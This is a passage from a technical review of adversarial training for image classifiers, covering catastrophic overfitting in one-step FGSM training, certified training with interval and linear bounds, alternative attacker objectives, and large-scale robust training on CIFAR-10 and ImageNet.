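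Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, rerunning the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every path. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, the model lost 69–77% of its robustness, mostly in roughly the last third.

Training minimises the loss under FGSM as an estimate of the worst-case loss φ. That estimate hardly changed, but φ must have risen, since PGD now fools most of the images that used to resist it. The run was therefore descending on a function that had stopped tracking φ, rather than getting stuck in a bad local minimum of φ. Something similar happens in the earlier two-peak example, where the attack keeps finding the lower peak.

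Pan's explanation of why the weights move is weaker. Pan argues that the training loss exerts almost no force along this direction, so gradient noise makes the weights drift, and averaging cancels the noise. But Pan also writes that plain FGSM training, which produced the measurements, has a persistent bias that eventually drags the average along, so something does push the weights. The average may also look robust because it moves slowly. Each batch moves it 0.05% of the way to the current weights, so it covers only about 5% of the distance in the 100 batches of the collapse. But in the benchmark's 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never in the other seven, so this delay can't fully explain its robustness either.

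To recover from collapse, Pan tests the network after each epoch with ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and resets the weights to their average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. In healthy runs the shortfall never exceeded 6.5 points, and in collapsing runs it was at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch. One run finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 8-point threshold, but with 7.9% when a 10-point threshold delayed the reset by an epoch, until the average had already deteriorated.

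The reset isn't enough to fix plain FGSM, which reached 38.3% with it, about the same as the benchmark's 37.3%. Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the reset collapsed to about 7.5%, while all four runs with it succeeded, averaging 50.5%. The combined method reached 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. All three are the best results of any one-step method in the comparison, and the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results also beat averaged PGD. The reset contributed little to those two results, because it never triggered in the reported runs on either data set. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

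### A hidden trigger

A backdoor attack on a neural network plants a small pattern, the trigger, in some training images so that the network learns to associate the trigger with a label. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that FGSM perturbations become such triggers. Since FGSM computes the perturbations from the correct label, the network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation and ignore the image.

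Zhao and colleagues' first piece of evidence comes from CIFAR-10 networks trained with ε = 16/255. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. They infer that the network has developed a second pathway that handles perturbations and dominates the input gradient. The collapsed networks were also at least as accurate on FGSM examples as on unaltered images, as one would expect if the perturbation helped.

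They then tested whether the perturbations of each class share a common pattern. They kept a running average of each class's perturbations and added a training term that rewards perturbations for differing from it. Random-start FGSM normally ended with zero accuracy under ten-step PGD. With the added term, it did not collapse and ended with 34.0%. This experiment supports the account better than the plots do, because it changes the supposed cause. The plots even seem to count against it, because it is hard to see how perturbations could reveal the class if those for different classes overlap completely. The trigger would have to be a small part of the perturbation that the plots don't show.

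Zhao and colleagues also borrowed remedies from research on backdoors. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on unaltered images helped for a while, but the collapse returned. They also penalized weights far from their layer's average to prevent the second pathway from forming, and report that this made training stable.

### Which explanation fits

These accounts mostly describe different parts of the same event. The loss surface curves between the image and the attacked point, so the one-step attack overshoots the peak. The backdoor account describes what the network learns at the attacked point, and Pan's measurements address why the training loss does not reveal the problem.

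Loss of local linearity is the best-supported explanation for the collapse. In experiments by Teymourian and colleagues and by Pan, gradient cosines fell before robust accuracy did, by about 50 batches in one case and 200 to 300 in the other. GradAlign, which acts directly on the curvature, also prevents the collapse in many settings. But encouraging local linearity doesn't always prevent it. ELLE, a later method that takes this approach, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one of its three runs must have failed badly.

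A fixed step size explains why the surface curves where it does, and the two zeros in Wong and colleagues' table are consistent with this explanation. The fixed step can't be the only cause, since the same step works at small ε. Label leakage may be another cause. LIET removes label information and was the most robust one-step method in the benchmark table, though other parts of the method may also contribute to its robustness. Fast-BAT also avoids the collapse. It doesn't take signs, so it doesn't change every pixel by the same amount.

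### How accurate the search has to be

More attack steps still help when everything else stays the same. Wong and colleagues found that seven-step PGD beat the best one-step variant by 4.6 points, although it also trained for more epochs. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 17.1% with two steps and 22.8% with seven. If both attacks used the usual step of 2/255, the two-step attack could move a pixel by only 4/255 from its random start, which may explain part of the difference. In the benchmark, averaged PGD beat N-FGSM by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. The best one-step methods close this gap with extra terms in the loss or a better starting point, and take roughly 40% to 55% as long.

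These differences are small compared with the damage from a collapse, and a moderately weak attack doesn't by itself cause one. Random-start FGSM leaves more than a third of the pixels short of the edge of the box and can still train a robust network. In the experiments with the stationarity measure FOSC, the early FGSM epochs even improved the final result. So the inner solution can be quite rough, as long as its error doesn't grow as the network adapts to the attack. The failures happened when the attack's error followed a pattern that the network could learn, such as a perturbation of constant size.

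Such a failure doesn't show up in the training loss, which is computed on examples from the same attack, but testing the model with a stronger attack on a few images can detect it. On CIFAR-10, running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch adds about a tenth to the computation of one-step training. However, the collapse can take fewer than 100 of the almost 400 batches in an epoch, so it may be complete before the next check.

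## Training experiments that replace the inner problem

Training against an attack reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss φ. When one-step training collapsed, this bound stayed low while φ rose. Training can instead reduce a computable upper bound on φ. If that bound becomes small, φ must be small too, regardless of what attacks are developed later.

Computing such an upper bound takes a fixed sequence of sums, products and ReLUs, as in an ordinary forward pass, with no search. Backpropagation therefore gives the bound's gradient with respect to θ, and SGD can minimise it directly, which is called certified training. This method keeps the attacker's original box, unlike the penalty of Sinha and colleagues. It also works for deep networks, whereas the convex reformulations cover only two-layer ones. The outer minimisation is still non-convex.

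### Interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks with the simplest such bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows the whole box of allowed inputs through the network, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every unit:

1. Start with the pixels. Each has its original value as the centre m of its interval and ε as the half-width r.
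2. At a layer of weighted sums with weights W and biases b, the new centres are Wm + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. At a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval, then work out the new centre and half-width.
4. After the last layer, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Compute the cross-entropy from these scores.

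The cross-entropy rises when the correct class's score falls or another class's score rises, so the result is at least φ. If the correct class still has the highest score in step 4, no allowed change to this image can make the network misclassify it.

The one-input network from the start of the report has the score 3 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(1 − 2x), with x between 0 and 2. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. This bound is below the true minimum of 0 because it combines the first unit's value at x = 2 with the second unit's value at x = 0. But it still gives a gradient to the second unit, which causes the worst case. PGD training gave that unit no gradient because it is off at x = 2.

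Interval arithmetic does not account for hidden units sharing an input. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] each ReLU has the interval [0, 1], so the difference gets the interval [−1, 1]. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that the bound can be very weak for an arbitrary network. It works in training because the network adapts until the bound is tight. For example, the interval for w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x) is [−w, w], although the true output is always 0, and training can shrink the interval by shrinking w. The bound therefore penalises networks that rely on similar units cancelling out, even where the cancellation is harmless. This probably explains some of the accuracy that certified training loses.

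An update takes roughly twice as much computation as in ordinary training, because each unit carries two numbers instead of one. With seven-step PGD, an update takes eight times as much as in ordinary training. But according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the original method raised ε gradually over hundreds of epochs to keep training stable, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

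### Linear bounds

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed a tighter bound in 2018, which keeps track of how each hidden unit depends on the input. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, describe it together with several relatives. Suppose the weighted sum a that enters a ReLU lies between l and u. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is always on or always off, and its output is exactly a or 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is undecided, and its output lies between two parallel lines:

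$$\lambda a\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\;\le\;\lambda(a-l),\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l}$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The method works backwards from the score, replacing each hidden unit with whichever of its two lines keeps the bound valid. The result is a linear expression in the pixels, and its worst case has the same closed form as for a linear classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such bounds are safe because the final set of outputs contains every output the network can produce, provided the shape drawn around each ReLU contains the ReLU's true graph.

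In the one-input network, the first unit is always on, so its output is x. The second has a = 1 − 2x between −3 and 1, so λ = ¼ and its output is at most 1 − x/2. The score is then at least 3 − x − 3(1 − x/2) = x/2, which is smallest at x = 0. This happens to be the exact answer:

| Method | Smallest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from the data point | 1 | 0.313 |
| True worst case | 0 | 0.693 |
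| Linear bound | 0 | 0.693 |
| Interval bound | −2 | 2.127 |

Linear bounds also give exactly 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0, 1], where both units are always on. On [−1, 1], where the units can be on or off, the linear bound is [−½, ½], which is half as wide as the interval bound but still not exact. Linear bounds also take more computation, because finding l and u for each hidden unit requires a separate pass back to the pixels.

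### Tighter bounds that train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues compared five bounds and found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, the opposite of what one would expect. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of how many images it certified as ε grew. They then trained new networks with each bound and certified them with that same bound, using ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

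| Bound | Tightness | Jumps in θ | Highly sensitive to θ | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2% | Out of memory |

hBox uses intervals for undecided ReLUs and exact expressions for the rest. CROWN has the same upper line as Wong and Kolter's bound but chooses the lower line separately for each unit. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

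hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so it would certify at least 86.8% of images on the MNIST network trained with intervals. Parameters that good therefore exist, but gradient descent on the hBox loss found worse ones. Since this training involves no attack that could have failed, the outer minimisation is the likely cause.

Jovanović and colleagues explain the result by two properties of the loss as a function of θ, the first of which is continuity. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is a weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by 0 if the interval of x + w extends at least as far below zero as above it, and by x + w otherwise. Its lower bound on the output is therefore 1 when w is just below zero and about 0 when w is just above. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect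 this jump, so a descent step can cross it and land in a much worse region.

The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound becomes when the weights move. If the first-layer weights shift by an amount t along the gradient, interval bounds change piecewise linearly in t. In Wong and Kolter's bound, t also appears in the fraction λ, and each further layer combines many such fractions. The bound becomes a ratio of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

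Jovanović and colleagues also varied the number of jumps directly. They loosened the interval bounds on MNIST, either by a constant amount or by an amount that moved up and down in a sawtooth pattern and never exceeded that constant. The constant version certified 80.0% of images. A coarse sawtooth, which has few jumps, certified 81.8%, because the tighter bound helped more than the jumps hurt. A sawtooth a thousand times finer but about equally tight certified only 57.0%, so many jumps did much more harm than the added looseness.

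In that study, changes that made a bound continuous tended to make it looser or more sensitive, and none of the modified bounds beat intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss over θ, so that gradient descent can use a tight bound. Another workaround is to start training with linear bounds and shift to intervals. Kaulen and colleagues tuned this method carefully and certified 60.9% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.0% for intervals alone.

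### Mixing attacks and bounds

Intervals overestimate φ and attacks underestimate it, so the most successful recent methods combine the two. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and others introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average of the losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

For the one-input network, these losses are 0.313 and 2.127, and α = 0.21 would give the true value of 0.693. But the right α differs between images and changes during training, so people choose a single value by trial and error. The average is also neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true loss, so a low training loss no longer proves that the true loss is low.

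SABR, from 2023, uses an attack to choose a small part of the box and computes interval bounds only there. In the one-input network, if the small box runs from 1.6 to 2, around the point PGD finds, the bound on the score is 1 and doesn't cover the worst case at x = 0. TAPS splits the network in two, computes interval bounds for the first part, and uses an attack on the second.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network (the student) learns to imitate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student's last hidden layer to resemble the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which keeps the interval loss but replaces the PGD loss in the average with one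 that trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image. The usual cross-entropy keeps falling however large the correct class's lead becomes, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for that lead.

With all these methods, a separate program called a verifier produces the proof after training. It first computes linear bounds. If these don't yield a proof for an image, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be either on or off and computes bounds for each case separately. It keeps splitting cases this way until it finds a proof or an adversarial example, or runs out of time. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it finds a proof.

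The table gives accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues collected most of the results, and the retuned ones come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
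| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

Mixing in an attack helps a lot at small ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the best mixed method's certified accuracy is 9 points higher than plain IBP's, and its accuracy on unaltered images is also much higher. At ε = 8/255, the best ReLU network in the table is only about half a point ahead of IBP in certified accuracy. CC-Dist's average certified accuracy over De Palma's six runs at this ε had a margin of error of half a point, so the order of the ReLU methods could be due to chance.

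SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, performs best at ε = 8/255 among the methods compared. Its architecture guarantees that changing each pixel by at most ε moves each class score by at most ε. If the correct class's score is more than 2ε above every other score, this guarantee proves that no such change can alter the prediction. The limit on score changes also seems to reduce SortNet's accuracy at smaller ε.

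Kaulen and colleagues doubt that the field has progressed as much as its papers suggest. They tuned four methods with the same automated search, using 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and in several cases the older methods nearly matched the newer ones. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, plain IBP reached 94.0%, the same as AD-CERT. They found that researchers commonly tune on the test images, which inflates the results. When they tuned on separate images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Their figures in the table also come from tuning on the test images, so the 30.7% on TinyImageNet is probably too high.

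### The price of a proof

Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT network with its PGD-trained teacher, which has the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the results were:

| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, PGD training | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| Student, AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The student is 20 points less accurate than the teacher on ordinary images and 5 points less accurate under AutoAttack, but a verifier can prove robustness for more of its images. The teacher's score is near zero because the verifier failed to prove anything about the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues stopped there. This doesn't show that the teacher is fragile. At smaller ε, verifiers can certify slightly more images for PGD-trained networks. De Palma tested 500 images per data set and certified 17.4%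 for a teacher on TinyImageNet, but only 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

AutoAttack gives an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and the verifier gives a lower limit. For the AD-CERT network, the true figure is between 35.8% and 36.7%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on at most about 1% of the images. This is direct evidence that a good attack can nearly solve the inner problem at ε = 8/255, but it applies only to networks that training has made easy to analyse. For the teacher, the two limits are 42 points apart.

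AD-CERT is also slower to train than PGD alone because it needs interval bounds, a PGD attack and a pass through the teacher for every batch. Verification can take even longer. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the comparison between methods.

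Scale also remains a problem. On ImageNet photos reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma certified 14.1% of images at ε = 1/255 and correctly classified 28.6% of unaltered ones.

### An attacker that aims for errors

Another way to replace the inner problem is to change what the attacker maximises. In the paper behind Cevher's talk on non-zero-sum games, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) start from the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This error has no useful gradient, so training uses the cross-entropy, which (suitably scaled) is an upper bound on the error. The defender can sensibly minimise this bound, because lowering it limits the error. But an attacker who maximises it may leave the prediction correct, as in the earlier three-class example.

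This can happen even with a linear classifier and an exact attack. Suppose the classifier's three scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the attack can move the data point (0, −1), which belongs to the first class, by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The cross-entropy is largest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. At (0.57, −0.43), the cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier is wrong.

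A low enough worst-case cross-entropy does guarantee robustness, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that training against such an attacker guarantees none. A wrong answer means the correct class has a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the exact worst-case cross-entropy on an input is lower than that, no allowed change causes an error. The guarantee is weak in practice, though, because an average worst-case loss above 0.69 doesn't limit the share of errors, and the narrow CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues ended training with an average loss of 1.11 even against the attack used in training.

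Their method, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), gives the two players different objectives:

1. For each wrong class j, run an attack that maximises the margin by which j beats the correct class, z_j − z_y.
2. Keep the change δ from the attack that reached the largest margin.
3. Hold δ fixed and take a descent step on the ordinary cross-entropy at x + δ.

If the attacks in step 1 find their true maxima, a positive margin means δ causes an error, and a negative one means no allowed change does. BETA gives the attacker the correct objective, but the search is no easier because a deep network's margins are still non-concave in δ.

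The separate objectives also remove the usual justification for step 3. Danskin's theorem allows δ to be held fixed because δ maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In BETA, δ maximises a margin instead, so the cross-entropy may change to first order as δ moves with θ, and the gradient omits this change. With two classes the problem disappears, because the cross-entropy depends only on the margin and maximising either one gives the same δ.

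On CIFAR-10, each step of BETA attacks nine wrong classes instead of running one attack, so ten-step BETA training needs about eight times as many passes through the network as ten-step PGD. But when used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times as fast.

### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues trained the same network with PGD and with BETA at ε = 8/255, and tested two checkpoints from each run. Each cell gives the result for the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, followed by the result at the end of training.

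| Training attack | Unaltered images | 40-step PGD | BETA attack | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% → 83.2% | 45.9% → 39.5% | 43.6% → 40.2% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% → 86.7% | 43.9% → 42.6% | 42.6% → 42.6% | 41.4% → 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% → 85.3% | 45.2% → 45.0% | 44.5% → 44.4% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% → 81.7% | 49.2% → 48.7% | 46.9% → 45.9% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

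The drop in the first row is an example of robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described in 2020. Robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first falls, then declines over the following epochs while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving.

This overfitting is therefore a failure of generalisation. The min-max objective averages the worst-case loss over the training images, and gradient descent is still lowering it when the test results get worse. A better optimiser would lower it further and probably make the overfitting worse. The usual remedy is to stop training early. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, robustness to PGD disappears on the training images as well.

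BETA's final networks were almost as robust as its best ones. Under the strongest attack in each case, ten-step BETA beat ten-step PGD by 4.7 points at the end of training but by only 0.7 points at the best checkpoint. Keeping PGD's best checkpoint therefore gives most of BETA's benefit with a fraction of the computation. The exact size of the PGD-trained network's drop between the two checkpoints is uncertain, because APGD, normally the stronger attack, left the final network with higher accuracy than the plain PGD attack did.

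Robey and colleagues argue that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Other researchers have reduced robust overfitting by smoothing the network's weights or outputs, while the attacker still maximised the cross-entropy. A two-class problem would be a good test, because the cross-entropy attacker and Robey and colleagues' attacker coincide there. If the wrong objective is the cause, PGD training shouldn't show robust overfitting on such a problem.

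### A quadratic bound at the attacked point

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the attack and change only the loss that the defender minimises. The cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and its curvature there is at most ½, however complicated the network is. Let f(x) be the vector of scores and Δf = f(x+δ) − f(x) the change that the attack causes. Then

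$$L(f(x+\delta))\;\le\;L(f(x))+\Delta f\cdot\nabla_f L(f(x))+\tfrac14\|\Delta f\|^2$$

The gradient ∇_f L is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, so it needs no extra backward pass. Suppose the scores for two classes are (2, 0) on the original image and (0, 1) on the attacked one, with the first class correct. The loss on the attacked image is 1.31, and the bound is 0.13 + 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.73. Minimising the bound rewards accuracy on the unaltered image and penalises any large change in the scores.

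This is an upper bound on the loss at the δ that the attack found, while certified training bounds the loss over the whole box. If the attack misses the worst case, the quadratic bound can lie below φ, so it can't certify anything. For the one-input network, with the rival's score fixed at zero, the bound at PGD's point x = 2 is 0.50, but the worst-case loss is 0.69.

You and Lee added the bound to existing methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

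| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.5% | 48.3% | 2.34 |
| PGD with the bound | 80.2% | 49.9% | 2.64 |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 45.2% | 0.58 |
| N-FGSM with the bound | 80.8% | 47.0% | 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 82.9% | 45.8% | 3.02 |
| GradAlign with the bound | 79.8% | 47.3% | 3.27 |
| FGSM from a random start | 84.3% | 43.3% | 0.86 |
| FGSM from a random start, with the bound | 71.1% | 38.5% | 1.16 |

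The bound improved robustness in the first three pairs by 1.6 to 1.8 points, but it increased training time by 8% to 21% and slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. You and Lee also tried a version that gradually shifts back to the usual loss during training. Combined with PGD, this version reached 82.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.0% under AutoAttack, both higher than plain PGD.

With FGSM from a random start, the bound made everything worse. You and Lee suspect that this attack often returns misleading changes, and that the extra terms then flatten the loss around them without benefit. The improvements elsewhere may come more from penalising changes in the scores than from the expression being an upper bound. TRADES, a 2019 method, also penalises how much an attack changes the network's output, but it doesn't use this bound. In the same comparison, it reached 50.2% under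 AutoAttack in 3.5 hours.

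## Large training runs on images and text

Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 44.0% to 73.7%. The networks and the number of training images grew, but the training attack hardly changed. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, and the record-holding network was trained with ten.

### Generated training images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table shows six of its CIFAR-10 entries. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

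| Year | Network | Added training images | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
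| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks in the four middle rows have the same architecture, so the added images probably account for most of the 13.6-point difference between them, although other parts of the training recipe also changed. The 2023 network did better with 50 million images than its predecessor with 100 million. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to a better image generator, a recent diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. On CIFAR-100, the same approach reached 42.7%, 8 points above the previous best.

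Extra images may help by reducing robust overfitting, since a network can't memorise tens of millions of images as easily as CIFAR-10's 50,000. If this is right, the added data improved generalisation without changing the min-max optimisation.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the diffusion model in a second way, by training the classifier to align its internal representations with the diffusion model's. This improved adversarial training across several settings and data sets.

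### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report the record run in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They first measured how much network size, data and data quality each contribute by training eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from seven generator settings. Each network saw almost every image only once. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. The seven settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5.

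They then fitted the test loss with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second the loss from having too few images. E is what remains when both are unlimited. B and E depend on the FID, so worse images both slow the progress and raise the floor.

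A run takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual 6·N·D for ordinary language model training. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from convolutions, which apply each weight at many positions in the image.

According to the fits, network size and the amount of data should grow at roughly the same rate when the generated images are good. For 100 times the compute, the best split is 9 to 13 times the parameters and 7 to 11 times the images. With the worst generator, it is 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the images, since more bad images add little.

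By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.6%, about a point higher. They trained their best network, with roughly 365 million parameters, on 500 million images, using over 10²¹ operations.

The fits also predict that this progress will slow and stop. For one of the better generators, the floor E is 0.56, and a run with 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times as many as the record run, would reach a loss of 0.61. Perfect images would lower the floor to 0.48, or to 0.52 in another version of the fit. The floor for perfect images corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Matching the human performance that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years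 on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of the time.

The fits predicted the losses for two generator settings outside the fitted data, and the settings they recommended produced the new record, so they seem reliable near the data. The ceiling is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and it applies to one training setup, because every run used WideResNets, the TRADES loss and a ten-step attack. If using a ten-step attack reduces robustness in a way that no amount of data can fix, E includes that effect, and the fit can't separate it from the rest of E.

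### Attacked images that have changed their class

Bartoldson and colleagues offer a different explanation for the floor: some attacked images no longer match their labels. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images, and the team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Some were too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class.

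Invalid images therefore account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error. The other 19 points come from images that a person could still recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.5%, assuming that people would get every image right that the network got right. They take the closeness of this estimate to the predicted ceiling as support for both figures, but two things weaken that support. The three people scored about 64% on the attacked versions of the 2,629 images and about 25 points more on the unaltered versions. They therefore misread roughly one in nine of these images without any attack, which accounts for about a third of their error on the attacked versions. The invalid images were also made by attacking one particular network, and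 attacking a different network would produce different ones.

Still, invalid images are a problem for the min-max objective itself. If the worst change inside the box turns a picture of a horse into a picture of something else, an exact inner maximisation will find that change, and the outer step will train the network to classify the altered picture as a horse. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that training attacks also produce such images. At ε = 8/255, a stronger training attack could therefore be harmful on some images even if it solves the stated problem better.

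### A billion photographs

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually allow changes of up to 4/255 to its images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used their method, AdvXL, to train a vision transformer with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. On ImageNet, the network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. The best earlier network, which had 197 million parameters and used about a twelfth of the training compute, reached 59.6% under AutoAttack.

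Web images have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses a fixed text encoder to turn each caption into a vector, and trains the image network to map each image to a vector close to its caption's. The inner maximisation is over changes to the image, and its solution is the change that makes the two vectors match least.

Most of the training uses small images and weak attacks to save compute. The largest run first processed 5.1 billion images of 84 × 84 pixels with two attack steps each, then 45 million larger images with three steps each. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

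The experiments varied the scale in stages. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images.

| Network | Training data | Images seen in the first stage | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
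| Large | + ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
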